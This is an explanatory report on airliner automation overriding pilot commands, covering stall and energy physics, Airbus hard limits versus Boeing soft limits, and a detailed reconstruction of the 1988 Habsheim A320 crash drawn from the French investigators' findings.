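# When aircraft automation overrides the pilots

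## What it means for automation to override a crew

Pilots and computers share control of a modern airliner. The pilots move a stick or control column, pedals and thrust levers. An autopilot can steer the aircraft for most of a flight, and other systems set engine thrust or keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The crew and the automation nearly always work towards the same flight path, but in a small number of accidents and near-accidents the pilots commanded one movement and the automation produced another, sometimes within a few hundred feet of the ground. These cases raise a question for designers and regulators about whether the crew's commands or the automation's should prevail when they conflict over a dangerous manoeuvre.

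The Boeing 247 airliner flew with an autopilot in 1933, according to *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020). Debate over cockpit automation intensified in the 1980s, when digital displays and flight computers arrived and crews shrank from three to two. Boy writes that the pilot's job shifted from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that control it. When regulators certified the Airbus A320 late in that decade, many experts thought it was easier to fly than its rivals, while others called its automation dangerous.

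### Lift, stall and energy

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is the angle of attack, and it enters the standard lift equation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) teaches to student pilots in the FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*:

L = C_L × ½ρV² × S

Here ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that grows with the angle of attack. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, so a slow aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay level. The FAA's illustration shows about 3 degrees at high speed, 6 at cruising speed and 12 at low speed.

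The lift coefficient increases with the angle of attack up to a critical angle, about 16 to 20 degrees depending on the design. The airflow then separates from the top of the wing and lift drops sharply, which is called a stall. A stalled wing still produces lift, but not enough to hold the aircraft up. Stalling depends on the angle of attack, not the speed, so a pilot who pulls hard out of a dive can stall well above the normal stalling speed.

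A pilot's most natural reaction to an obstacle is to pull back, which raises the nose and increases the angle of attack. Below the critical angle, this adds lift and the aircraft climbs, at least briefly, but beyond that angle it reduces lift and adds a great deal of drag. A computer that blocks a pull close to the stall may therefore be preserving the climb the pilot wanted or, if its designers set the limit cautiously, preventing the pilot from using the last available lift. Determining which requires figures for the particular aircraft and moment.

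An aircraft needs more than lift to keep climbing. It stores energy as height and speed, and the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* gives the total as mgh + ½mV², where m is mass, g is gravity, h is height and V is speed. Dividing by weight gives the "energy height", h + V²/2g, which is how high the aircraft would get if it traded all its speed for altitude. An aircraft at 6,000 feet and 100 knots has roughly the same energy height, 6,500 feet, as one at 4,000 feet and 240 knots. The elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, mostly trades height for speed or speed for height. New energy has to come from the engines, and energy height rises at a rate of (T − D)V/W, which is thrust minus drag, times speed, divided by weight. A steady 10-degree climb takes thrust equal to the drag plus 17 percent of the aircraft's weight.

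An aircraft that is low and slow can't gain much height quickly from either thrust or speed. A jet engine needs several seconds to go from idle to full thrust. The elevator works at once, but the aircraft may have little speed to trade for height. By the energy-height formula, slowing from 250 to 240 knots gains a little over 200 feet, while slowing from 120 to 110 knots gains about 100, ignoring drag. Drag also rises as an aircraft slows towards the stall, and the FAA warns that in the worst case even full throttle leaves no surplus thrust for climbing. The pilot must then lower the nose and gain speed before climbing. This loses height, so below some critical height the aircraft will hit the ground whatever the pilot does.

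### Five systems and what each can do to a pilot's command

Automated devices differ widely in how much power they have over the pilot. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) grade the authority that one agent, human or machine, holds over a shared resource such as a control surface. The weakest grade is access, which means the agent can use the resource. The next is "pre-emptability", which means it can take the resource from the other agent at any moment. The strongest is a "control guarantee", which means the other agent cannot take the resource back. Any gain in authority for one agent is a loss for the other. If both can pre-empt, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais regard as inefficient or even dangerous.

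An autopilot moves the control surfaces to carry out a task, called its mode, such as holding a height, landing or flying a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off an approach and climbs away under high thrust. It can push against a pilot's hands, but the pilot can normally disconnect it. eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the US rule for airliner autopilots, requires a quick-disconnect control on both control wheels and bars the autopilot from creating a hazard when the crew pushes against it. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on meeting that rule, recommends a design that disconnects by itself when a pilot applies significant force to the controls. It mentions 25 pounds as a suitable figure on some aircraft, and higher forces for approaches, landings and go-arounds.

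Trouble tends to start below that threshold. On most airliners the whole horizontal stabilizer can tilt to trim the aircraft, and it is larger than the elevator attached to it and can overpower it. If a pilot pushes steadily on the controls and the autopilot responds by slowly tilting the stabilizer the other way, the aircraft ends up badly out of balance. The FAA therefore advises that automatic trim should not run against the pilot in this way. An autopilot can also create danger without opposing the pilot. FAA guidance describes autopilots that worked at the limit of their authority for long periods without the crew noticing, which can lead to loss of control when the autopilot disconnects.

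An autothrottle (Airbus calls it autothrust) sets engine thrust. It controls how much energy the engines add, but not the aircraft's pitch, so if a pilot raises the nose while the autothrottle holds the engines near idle, the aircraft loses speed. Pilots can override it by moving the thrust levers, and the FAA advises that this should take only one hand. The FAA also accepts autothrottles that turn themselves on at unsafe speeds, provided the crew can clearly see that this has happened and why.

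Fly-by-wire aircraft are fundamentally different because the pilot's inputs go to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a flight control law, the rule that turns a stick movement into a surface movement. Every ordinary command already passes through the computers, so there is no moment at which they take the controls. This is not an override in itself, since the computers may move a surface very differently from the stick and still produce exactly the turn or climb the pilot commanded. But fly-by-wire makes it easy to program the computers to reject some commands.

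Those refusals come from envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits of angle of attack, speed, bank, pitch or load. A pilot can exceed a soft limit by using more force. A hard limit, such as the one Airbus chose for the A320's angle of attack, holds however far the pilot pulls. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, a hard limit gives the machine a control guarantee over part of the aircraft's possible behaviour and leaves the rest to the crew.

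The stick pusher, a cruder system, pushes the control column forward to lower the nose as the wing nears its critical angle. SKYbrary's *Stick Pusher* (2025) explains that some aircraft types have one because their natural aerodynamics alone do not meet the international requirements for behaviour before a stall and recovery from it. A pilot can usually overpower a pusher by pulling hard enough, which helps if a sensor has failed but is dangerous if the wing really is about to stall.

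These systems also differ in how quickly they respond. Boy, following the airline captain Etienne Tarnowski, describes layers of automation with typical response times of about half a second for holding a single quantity such as speed or heading, 15 seconds for guidance and a minute for navigation. Pilots who disagree with the automation about the route have time to discuss it, but a disagreement about the nose's next movement may be over before either pilot has spoken.

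### Conflict and override

A conflict occurs when the crew and the automation command different movements of the same aircraft and each can act on the controls. In *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*, Pizziol (2013) similarly attributes such conflicts to both agents being able to decide and act, in ways that may be incompatible. The European Aviation Safety Agency's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006) lists "conflicting actions" by the crew and the autopilot among the contributors to a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan.

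The definition excludes some things that people loosely call fighting the computer, such as a stall warning horn, which may contradict the pilot but moves no controls, and a jammed elevator, which blocks the pilot's input but issues no commands. A conflict can, however, occur without the crew knowing about it. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, treat pilot and autopilot as two agents sharing the guidance of the flight, and focus largely on mode changes that the pilot never notices. They also single out "operator authority limits", where the pilot's action has no effect.

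Tessier and Dehais define conflict as a situation in which one agent's goal prevents the other from reaching its own. For accidents, commands are a better measure than goals because a flight recorder stores stick and lever positions but not intentions. Near the stall, the crew and the automation may also command opposite movements while sharing the goal of staying in the air.

In this report, automation overrides the crew when it refuses, weakens or reverses what the pilot commands, and a pilot who regains control from it "takes over". The FAA uses "override" in the opposite sense, to mean that the crew opposes or alters what an engaged autopilot or autothrottle is doing without first switching it off.

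Final authority is the power to decide what the aircraft does when the crew and the automation disagree. It differs from responsibility. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines on procedures and training, pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times, and the pilot flying is considered to be controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. On an aircraft with hard limits, pilots are therefore responsible for the flight path even at those limits, where they don't have final authority over it.

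### A test for each case

Three questions separate the cases in which a machine wrongly overrode its crew from those that merely look that way:

1. What did the crew command?
2. What did the machine do instead?
3. Would the crew's command have been safer?

Flight recorders can often answer the first two questions, though not always clearly. A crew can issue two conflicting commands at once, for instance by leaving the autopilot in one mode while pushing the column in a direction that suits another. Sometimes the answer to the second question is "nothing different", in which case there was no override, even if the pilots strongly felt there was.

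The third is the hardest to establish, because a command is correct only by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody observed that. Investigators have to reconstruct it from performance data, calculations or simulator flights, and the answer can depend on a few feet of height or a second of engine response. An autopilot that Pizziol and colleagues built for a flight simulator gives a simple example. If the pilot has selected level flight and the speed comes within 5 knots of the maximum, the autopilot overrides that selection and climbs at 1,000 feet per minute to shed speed. The climb is probably the safer choice in empty sky but not with another aircraft just above, and the autopilot's logic is the same in both cases.

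If the aircraft was already too low for any recovery, the automation may have overridden the pilot without changing the outcome.

Where the two commands would have led to different results, there are four outcomes:

- The crew is right and the machine prevails: the automation blocks a manoeuvre that would have avoided or softened the accident.
- The crew is right and the crew prevails: the pilots disconnect or overpower the automation and recover the aircraft.
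- The machine is right and the machine prevails: a protection stops the pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft.
- The machine is right and the crew prevails: the pilots defeat a sound protection and lose an aircraft it could have saved.

Accident files are a poor guide to how often overrides help or harm, because a protection that contributes to a crash gets a public inquiry, while one that prevents a stall may leave only a line in a maintenance record. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of US authorities, industry and researchers, credited autopilots, autothrottles and related systems with a significant part in aviation's safety record. That judgement covers the systems as a whole and can't be used to determine who was right in any one conflict.

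In this scheme, "right" describes one command at one moment, not the whole flight. A crew can fly too low and too slowly, with the engines at idle, and then call for the manoeuvre that offers the best remaining chance. If the automation blocks that manoeuvre, the override is wrong, even though the crew created the danger. Poor airmanship in the minutes before a crash does not show that the final command was a bad one.

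The official investigators of the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 during an air display at Habsheim, France, disagreed with the many accounts that say the automation overrode a crew that was right.

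## How the A320's computers limit what a pilot can do

Whether the automation overrode the crew at Habsheim depends partly on which commands an A320's computers could block in 1988. The Bureau Enquetes-Accidents' *Final Report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988*, the French investigators' account of the crash, describes these limits. The A320 was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, so few airline pilots had flown with limits like these.

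### From the sidestick to the tail

An A320 pilot steers with a small stick beside the seat, called a sidestick. Pulling it back sends an electrical signal to the flight control computers, which also receive sensor measurements such as speed, height and angle of attack. The computers use the flight control law to combine the signal with the measurements, then send the resulting command to actuators that move the elevator. According to the FAA, the ailerons, spoilers, flaps and tailplane trim also work this way.

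The computers can also move the elevator without a command from the pilot. For instance, if turbulence lifts the nose while the stick is centred, they bring it back down.

For most of a flight, the stick commands load factor, which is lift divided by weight. In steady level flight it is 1, or "1 g", and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy. With the stick centred, the normal control law, called C*, holds the load factor near 1 and the aircraft roughly keeps its current path. Pulling the stick back commands more than 1 g, and the path curves upwards. The law also includes terms for pitch rate and changes in speed, which damp the response.

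The control law changes near the ground. As the aircraft descends through 50 feet on the radio altimeter, the computers store its pitch attitude, the angle of the nose to the horizon. Between 50 and 30 feet, they replace the load-factor term with the difference between the stored and current attitudes, phasing in the change over a second. When the stick is centred, the aircraft then tends to hold the pitch attitude it had at 50 feet.

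Below 30 feet, the computers shift the stored attitude to 2 degrees nose-down over eight seconds. The nose sinks unless the pilot pulls back, much as it does in a conventional aircraft close to the runway.

Pilots can barely feel most of these changes. Pilots on the investigation commission flew an A320 level over the runway at Toulouse at each of these heights. They couldn't feel the change at 50 feet or the switch to alpha protection. Below 30 feet they had to pull progressively harder to stay level, but they didn't find this difficult. Smooth changes make the aircraft easier to fly, but pilots can't tell from its behaviour which law is in force.

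### Alpha protection and alpha floor

With the landing gear down and the flaps set as they were at Habsheim, alpha protection (alpha is the usual symbol for angle of attack) took over at 14.5 degrees. It replaced the load-factor or attitude term with the difference between the measured angle of attack and 14.5 degrees, so the stick in effect commanded an angle of attack. Even with the stick fully back, the aircraft would not go beyond 17.5 degrees, a maximum the designers set to keep a margin below the stall.

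Alpha protection took priority over the other control laws, and the crew could not switch it off. It was part of the normal system, not a backup for use after a failure. At Habsheim it was active for roughly the last four seconds before the aircraft reached the trees. Airbus later changed some of the protection's behaviour.

Alpha floor controlled thrust instead of pitch. Above 100 feet, it applied power automatically when the angle of attack reached 15 degrees. Airbus intended it mainly for sharp changes in wind on approach, which can make an aircraft lose much of its airspeed within seconds.

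The crew could inhibit alpha floor, but not alpha protection. They could stop alpha floor on a single occasion by pressing a disconnect button on the thrust levers, disengaging the autothrottle or pulling the levers to idle. Holding a disconnect button for more than 30 seconds inhibited it permanently.

An A320 flying at 90 feet with its engines at idle had protection against stalling, but no automatic thrust to stop it from losing energy.

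### What the protection cannot do

The lift equation from the previous section shows how much a pilot can gain by pulling back. Dividing lift by the aircraft's weight W gives the load factor n:

n = L/W = (C_L × ½ρV² × S)/W

Suppose the wing is at the largest lift coefficient that the computers permit. At one particular speed, V_min, lift then exactly equals weight and n is 1. At any other speed, everything in the equation except the speed stays the same, so the largest available load factor is approximately:

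n_max ≈ (V/V_min)²

At minimum speed, the wing's maximum permitted lift equals the aircraft's weight, so no lift remains to curve the path upwards. If the pilot pulls harder, an aircraft with alpha protection stays at its maximum angle and one without it stalls. Neither climbs unless the engines first add speed or enough thrust to help hold the aircraft up.

At 1.2 times minimum speed, the available load factor is 1.2², or 1.44. The spare 0.44 g accelerates the aircraft upwards at about 14 feet per second per second. Starting from level flight, the aircraft would rise about 7 feet after one second and 28 feet after two. A real aircraft would rise less, because the nose takes time to come up and the extra drag slows the aircraft. Once it slows to 1.1 times minimum speed, the spare load factor is only 0.21.

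The formula leaves out the upward pull of the engines when the nose is high, and it assumes that the flaps don't move. V_min also depends on the maximum angle of attack the designers allow. If their limit left, say, 5 percent of the wing's maximum lift unused, a pilot who could reach 1.44 g under protection could have reached about 1.52 g without it. For a pilot flying near the ground at minimum speed, the limit would withhold 0.05 g of lift.

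Airbus keeps some margin between the maximum angle of attack and the stalling angle because a pilot who pulls back abruptly will briefly overshoot the limit. In the Flight Test Safety Workshop's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), Terry Lutz, who helped the US pilots' union evaluate Airbus aircraft and later worked for Airbus, described how the company sets this margin. Test pilots find the stalling angle in every configuration. Then, with the engines at idle, they slow the aircraft by one knot per second until it reaches the proposed maximum angle, and roll from side to side. Later they repeat the exercise, slowing by three knots per second.

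Shaking also affects where Airbus sets the limit. A pilot who feels heavy buffeting while trying to clear a mountain may think the aircraft is about to stall and ease the stick forward. Airbus therefore allows no more than 0.2 g of buffet at the pilot's seat. A pilot from the certifying authority devised a harsher test that Airbus had not planned, a fast deceleration followed by full back stick. The aircraft coped, according to Lutz, but Airbus adjusted the tuning slightly.

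### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus also limits load factor to protect the structure. Lutz gives the hard limits as −1 to +2.5 g, 15 degrees nose-down to 30 degrees nose-up, and 67 degrees of bank. By the formula above, an aircraft can reach 2.5 g only at or above 1.58 times its minimum speed. At lower speeds, the pilot reaches the angle-of-attack limit first. Arguments over the 2.5 g limit therefore concern fast aircraft, usually ones recovering from a dive, and have little bearing on a slow pass over an airfield.

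Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. As the aircraft nears a limit, the control column becomes harder to move and the crew get warnings. A guarded switch on the overhead panel also disconnects the primary flight computers. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, notes that Airbus pilots have no comparable switch.

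The reason the two companies diverged isn't entirely clear. Rogers cites unpublished research suggesting that a gradual increase in force works poorly on a stick that moves only a little, so Airbus may have had no choice once it adopted the sidestick. Brennan and Li (2017), in *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*, mention the commercial explanation that the manufacturers wanted to set their products apart and avoid a price war.

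Airbus argues that a hard limit helps a frightened pilot get more performance from the aircraft. In a conventional airliner, a pilot who receives a terrain warning must raise the nose at about 3 degrees per second, since a faster pull could stall or overstress the aircraft. The pilot must then hold the wing at the angle where the stick shaker, a stall warning, just begins to vibrate the column, while speed, thrust and control forces change.

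In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, as its crew tried to climb clear of it. The Colombian investigators, whom Rogers quotes, thought the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point where it first struck if the crew had flown perfectly at the angle of attack that triggers the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. The crew had left the speed brakes extended. In the same situation, an Airbus pilot selects full thrust and pulls the stick all the way back, and the computers bring the aircraft to the maximum permitted angle of attack or load factor and retract the speed brakes.

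John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, made the company's case in an interview with Evans (1999) in *Safety in Avionics*. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers, so Lauber saw little reason to let them into a region they had never trained for. He also argued that the same protections would keep the aircraft out of most situations where a pilot might want more than 2.5 g.

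Rogers, an A320 captain, wanted to keep the protections but let pilots override them. US rules require the structure to withstand 3.75 g, 50 percent more than the 2.5 g limit. An A320 can generate more than 2.5 g in parts of its flight envelope, but the computers restrict the control surfaces to prevent it. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to use the margin above 2.5 g when the alternative was hitting the ground, arguing that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

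The extra load factor can save a lot of height. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and pulls out at constant speed and load factor, the height it loses is:

Δh = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

By this calculation, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 350 knots loses about 930 feet while pulling out at 2.5 g and 520 feet at 3.75 g. The calculation ignores the time needed to build up the load, but the difference is large enough to matter. Rogers also describes a simulated Boeing 727 upset in which the pilot pulled between 3.5 and 4 g, lost more than 5,000 feet and recovered with less than 5,000 feet to spare.

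Rogers also suggests, less convincingly, that an A320 weighing 130,000 pounds could survive 4.9 g. The figure comes from simple scaling, since a lighter aircraft puts less load on its structure at a given g. The scaling ignores how the loads spread through the structure, and Rogers concedes that no engineering analysis supported the figure.

The proposed remedy was a button on the sidestick. In the version Evans describes, one press would raise the limit to 3 g and a second would raise it to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra half-g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one, and that nobody had data on which to base procedures or training. The stall objection seems weaker if the button could raise the load limit while leaving alpha protection in place. The training objection is harder to answer, because a pilot would probably have to decide to press the button within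 a second or two, while disoriented.

The union argued more broadly that designers can't foresee every emergency. Rogers gives the example of the Airbus A300, whose cockpit displays had a monitor that reset them if the aircraft rolled too abruptly. The designers assumed that no A300 would exceed the rate that triggered a reset, but one did during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost their displays.

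The F-16 fighter is a closer parallel because it has hard limits. During testing, one became stuck in a deep stall, a stable condition at a very high angle of attack, and the pilot needed a parachute fitted to the aircraft to recover. The flight data showed that the pilot still had a little pitch control. Lutz, who worked on the programme, says the engineers then added a switch that gave pilots direct control of the horizontal tail, which they could use to rock the aircraft out of the stall. This is good evidence that a hard limit can obstruct a recovery its designers did not foresee, though it doesn't show that an airliner, with very different aerodynamics, needs the same switch.

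### Terrain-escape tests

The union also tested the designs in flight, with Rogers and other evaluators flying simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. They wanted to compare hard with soft limits, and to learn whether the 3-degree-per-second pull-up that airlines taught for conventional aircraft made sense in fly-by-wire ones.

In the A330, pulling the stick fully back raised the nose at about 6 degrees per second, and the aircraft spent 5.3 seconds below its starting height, compared with 7.8 seconds with the slower pull. According to Lutz, by the time the slower pull had brought the aircraft back to its starting height, the full pull would have put it 115 feet higher. The evaluators found no added risk of exceeding the aircraft's limits, but no US operator had thought it prudent to follow Airbus's advice to pull fully back.

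The comparison between manufacturers was much closer. When the pilots made set control inputs, neither design had a distinct advantage. When they adjusted their inputs to reach a target, they did so faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 allowed higher pitch rates and load factors, but it didn't necessarily lose less height. In the 777, pulling aggressively to 17.5 degrees of pitch generally worked better than using the conventional pitch rate of 3 degrees per second.

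The evaluators nevertheless preferred the 777's soft limits, and Rogers calls this a subjective judgement about situations that designers might not foresee. If anything, the flight results favour Airbus, and they are somewhat more credible because they came from a union that wanted the opposite design. But evaluation pilots flew planned manoeuvres in two different aircraft, so the results can't show what an ordinary crew would do in a real emergency.

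Brennan and Li cite a 1995 survey of Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas pilots in which only the Airbus pilots favoured hard limits. They also cite later research suggesting that pilots generally prefer whatever they fly, so pilots' opinions don't settle the question either. Brennan and Li's own analysis of 188 incident reports found no sign that either philosophy harmed crews, but a sample of that size would probably miss a problem that arises only in very rare emergencies.

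### China Airlines Flight 006

Supporters of soft limits often cite a near-disaster over the Pacific on February 19, 1985. The aircraft, a Boeing 747SP, had conventional controls, with neither hard nor soft fly-by-wire limits. It rolled over and fell from about 41,000 feet to 9,500 feet before the captain stabilised it, and it landed safely at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the peak loads as 4.8 and 5.1 g. The forces tore off the outer parts of the horizontal stabilizer and permanently bent the wings, but only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

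Rogers lists the flight among cases where a crew needed or used more than 2.5 g to recover. The crew did exceed 2.5 g, but the NTSB account gives little reason to think they needed to. The 4.8 g peak came at 30,552 feet, and the aircraft then fell another 20,000 feet. The 5.1 g peak, at 19,083 feet, accompanied a pull-up that slowed the descent. But by about 14,000 feet the recorded airspeed had dropped to between 54 and 110 knots, far below the aircraft's normal stalling speed of about 155 knots.

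The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Before that, according to the NTSB, the crew were probably disoriented and did not believe their instruments. The 747 survived about 5 g, which supports Rogers's point about structural margins but doesn't show that a 2.5 g limit would have caused a crash.

Lauber argued that an Airbus would never have got into the dive. The 747 had lost power on its outer right engine, and its autopilot tried to hold height while the speed fell. The autopilot could not use the rudder, and it reached the limit of its roll control before the captain disconnected it. (Evans writes that it disconnected itself.) Lauber said the low-speed protection on an A340 would have let the aircraft descend to maintain its speed. His argument is plausible for this flight, but it is weaker for an aircraft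 that another aircraft's wake has already thrown outside its limits, which was one of Rogers's main worries.

### Current Airbus and Boeing types

According to Airbus's *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), every Airbus airliner programme since the A320 has had envelope protection as standard. The protections survive any single system failure, but some combinations of failures can remove part or all of them. In its 2023 conditions for the A321neo XLR, the FAA described the limiting functions of such systems as preventing pilots from exceeding limits "inadvertently or intentionally". The FAA set separate conditions in 2024 for the aircraft's alpha-floor function. Lutz describes Airbus's alpha floor as applying full thrust whatever the position of the thrust levers, whereas in 1988 pulling them to idle could inhibit it.

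Boeing's 777 and 787 also have envelope protection, though Brennan and Li described Boeing's philosophy in 2017 as one of soft limits. The 737 has largely conventional controls, but the MAX version added MCAS, which could move the stabilizer nose-down without a pilot's command.

Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. It counts the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among these aircraft, so the figure doesn't show that hard limits are better than soft ones. Newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways.

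Regulators have not imposed either design. The FAA's 2017 conditions for aircraft that limit load factor set no upper bound on the limit and do not require manufacturers to install a limiter.

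## The Habsheim crash and the official findings

On June 26, 1988, an Air France A320 with 136 people on board flew low and slowly past the crowd at an air show at Habsheim, near Mulhouse in eastern France, and hit the forest beyond the runway. Air France had received the aircraft two days earlier, and it had flown only 22 and a half hours. The French transport minister set up an investigation commission the next day. This account follows the commission's findings in the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents' *Final Report*. The commission's task was to prevent future accidents, and it did not try to establish who was at fault.

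### A file read on Sunday morning

The Mulhouse flying club had chartered the aircraft through Air Charter, an Air France subsidiary, for a day of passenger flights. Two sightseeing trips from Basle-Mulhouse airport were each to start with a visit to the club's air show.

Air France staff prepared a file for the crew, which reached the A320 flight division on Friday afternoon, just as the technical assistant who received it was leaving. It contained maps, a landing chart, a flight plan and some messages, but didn't specify which runway to fly along or how high. The captain was flying on Saturday and the first officer had the day off, so they first read the file on Sunday morning, and nobody talked them through it. They didn't know the airfield, hadn't scouted it and had never flown a display. They weren't at the briefing the show's organiser gave the other pilots that morning, but this didn't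 worry the organiser because earlier Air France displays had gone well.

Air France told the commission that it had studied the flypast for runway 02, a paved strip 1,000 metres long. The commission pointed out that this runway was too weak for an A320, and that the staff could not have known which runway the organisers would choose.

The planned height of 100 feet was also below the 170 feet that French regulations required. An internal Air France note from October 1987, written to stop display flights from going too low, set a minimum of 100 feet for passes over a runway in landing configuration and 300 feet with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Air France had made more than 20 display passes at 100 feet since 1987, and the authorities had acted only once, over a pass below the minimum. A crew could easily have taken 100 feet as normal and authorised.

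In *Question écrite n° 425*, the deputy Roland Blum asked the government about the flight's preparation. The transport minister replied that the 170-foot minimum applied above any obstacle. The trees at Habsheim were about 40 feet high, so an aircraft had to be about 210 feet above the ground to cross the forest legally. The minister also noted that a 1984 order banned passengers from flights of this kind.

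### The captain's plan

The captain, Michel Asseline, ran Air France's A320 training subdivision and had 138 hours on the type. The first officer, Pierre Mazières, was also a captain and had 44 hours on it. Each had more than 10,000 flying hours in total, and the airline chose them partly because they were managers.

Asseline explained the first pass while taxiing. The aircraft would fly level at 100 feet with its landing gear down and its flaps at position 3, a normal landing setting. It would slow until it reached the maximum angle of attack that the computers allowed. Asseline would disengage alpha floor, the automatic full-thrust function, and Mazières would adjust the engines to hold the height. On Asseline's signal, Mazières would select TOGA, the highest thrust setting, while Asseline pulled up and banked away. Mazières would then fly a second pass at 340 knots and 100 feet, although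 the company minimum for that configuration was 300 feet.

Asseline said he had done the slow manoeuvre 20 times. The commission thought the number was probably right but doubted that he had done it so low. It also noted that the flight differed in an important way from training, in which A320 pilots practised the manoeuvre from steady level flight near minimum speed. Holding level at that speed already takes considerable engine power, so full thrust arrives quickly and the aircraft climbs almost at once, even with the stick fully back. The plan for Habsheim relied on the same conditions, since Mazières was supposed to hold the aircraft level with engine power before the go-around began.

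The request to disengage alpha floor suggests that Asseline did not originally mean to go below 100 feet, where the function was inactive anyway.

The plan didn't specify where the pilots would begin the go-around, or which of them would watch the instruments and which would look outside. The runway they eventually used was also too short for a long, steady pass. It was 640 metres long, which an aircraft at 122 knots covers in about 10 seconds.

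### The last 25 seconds

The A320 took off at 12:41 UTC (2:41 p.m. local time) and levelled off about 1,000 feet above the ground. The crew found the airfield late and began descending only 5.5 nautical miles from it, at roughly 190 to 200 knots. That left too little distance to lose height and speed and then settle into level flight. The crew reduced the engines to idle at 12:44:14 and left them there for 80 seconds.

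Asseline saw the spectators standing along runway 34R and realised that it was the display line. The runway was a grass strip with a forest of oak and birch 60 metres beyond its far end. He decided to fly along it but did not tell Mazières. The aircraft descended from 90 to 46 feet during the gentle right turn to line up.

The table counts back from 12:45:39, less than a second before the aircraft first touched the trees. Fan speed is the rotation speed of the large fan at the front of each engine, as a percentage of a reference speed.

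| Seconds before | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Engines | Stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 151 | Idle | Not yet levelling off |
| 17 | 50 | 141 | Idle | Not yet levelling off |
| 13 | 40 | 132 | Idle, 29% fan speed | About 4° nose-up |
| 6 | 32 | 122 | Idle | 6–7° nose-up |
| 5 to 4 | 32 | 122 | Levers to TOGA, fan speed starting to rise | 6–7° nose-up |
| 1 | 24 | 112 | 67% fan speed | Fully back |
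| 0 | 34 | 114 | 83–84% fan speed | Fully back |

At 100 feet and 151 knots, the aircraft's energy height was about 1,110 feet. Nineteen seconds later, at 32 feet and 122 knots, it had fallen to about 690 feet. Only 68 feet of the loss came from descending, and almost all the rest came from slowing down with the engines at idle.

Asseline pushed the thrust levers forward himself. Retellings disagree about this, perhaps because the plan gave the job to Mazières, who calls "TOGA" on the recording about three seconds later. The plan also called for Mazières to add some thrust earlier to keep the aircraft level, but neither pilot did. About three seconds after moving the levers, Asseline began pulling the stick back to its stop. The commission thought he had probably just become aware of the danger.

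The Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents account puts the angle of attack when the pilot applied power at 13 degrees in its description of the recorder data, but at 15 degrees in its formal findings. The lower figure fits the rest of the evidence better, because alpha protection took over at 14.5 degrees, which the commission placed up to a second after he applied power.

Some accounts also confuse angle of attack with pitch, which was 14 degrees when the aircraft reached the trees. The two angles are easy to mix up because they are nearly equal in level flight with the wings level.

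### How the aircraft got so low

The crew had plenty of warning about their height. Mazières told Asseline when they reached 100 feet and added "watch, watch" while they were still descending at about 600 feet per minute. A synthetic voice then called out 40, 50 and 40 feet, followed by 30 feet three times. Mazières had twice broken off mid-sentence when the voice spoke, so it was loud enough to hear over the headsets. When he warned about pylons ahead, Asseline told him not to worry. The pylons were about 1.5 kilometres away, and Mazières did not mention the much closer trees.

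The investigators traced the order of the height calls, which had looked suspicious at first, to a clump of trees just before the runway. The radio altimeter measures the distance to whatever is below the aircraft, so its reading fell abruptly over the trees. The reading passed the trigger heights for the 50-foot and 40-foot calls less than 0.4 seconds apart, and the system skipped the 50-foot call and made the 40-foot one. The voice announced 50 feet a few seconds later, when the aircraft actually reached that height.

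The commission could not determine whether Asseline had deliberately gone below 100 feet. If he hadn't, he was probably judging his height by eye, and the surroundings could have misled him. He was used to runways 2 or 3 kilometres long with control towers about 100 feet high. Habsheim had a short grass strip and a 40-foot tower, which could have made the aircraft seem higher than it was. The raised nose also put his eyes well above the tail, and from a distance the forest looked like a change in the colour of the grass.

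The barometric altimeter was accurate to only about 30 feet at low altitude, and rounding in the pressure setting could add another 15 feet of error. These errors might explain a pass at 70 feet instead of 100, but not why the crew did not respond to the radio altimeter's repeated callouts of 30 feet.

### Why the thrust came late

A jet engine's heavy rotating parts take time to gain speed. At Habsheim, the fans needed about four seconds to go from 29 to 67 percent, but only one more second to reach 83 percent. The aircraft was in the trees by then. If Mazières had been holding the aircraft level with thrust, the engines might already have been turning at 67 percent, and the same lever movement would then have brought them to 83 percent in about a second.

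Asseline applied power as the aircraft passed the control tower, 250 metres before the end of the runway and about 310 metres from the forest. At around 120 knots, an aircraft covers 310 metres in five seconds, which matches the recorded timing.

Both pilots said afterwards that the engines had not delivered the thrust they asked for. Members of the commission felt the same lack of response when they reproduced the manoeuvre in flight. The pilots' impression is therefore understandable, but it isn't good evidence of a fault.

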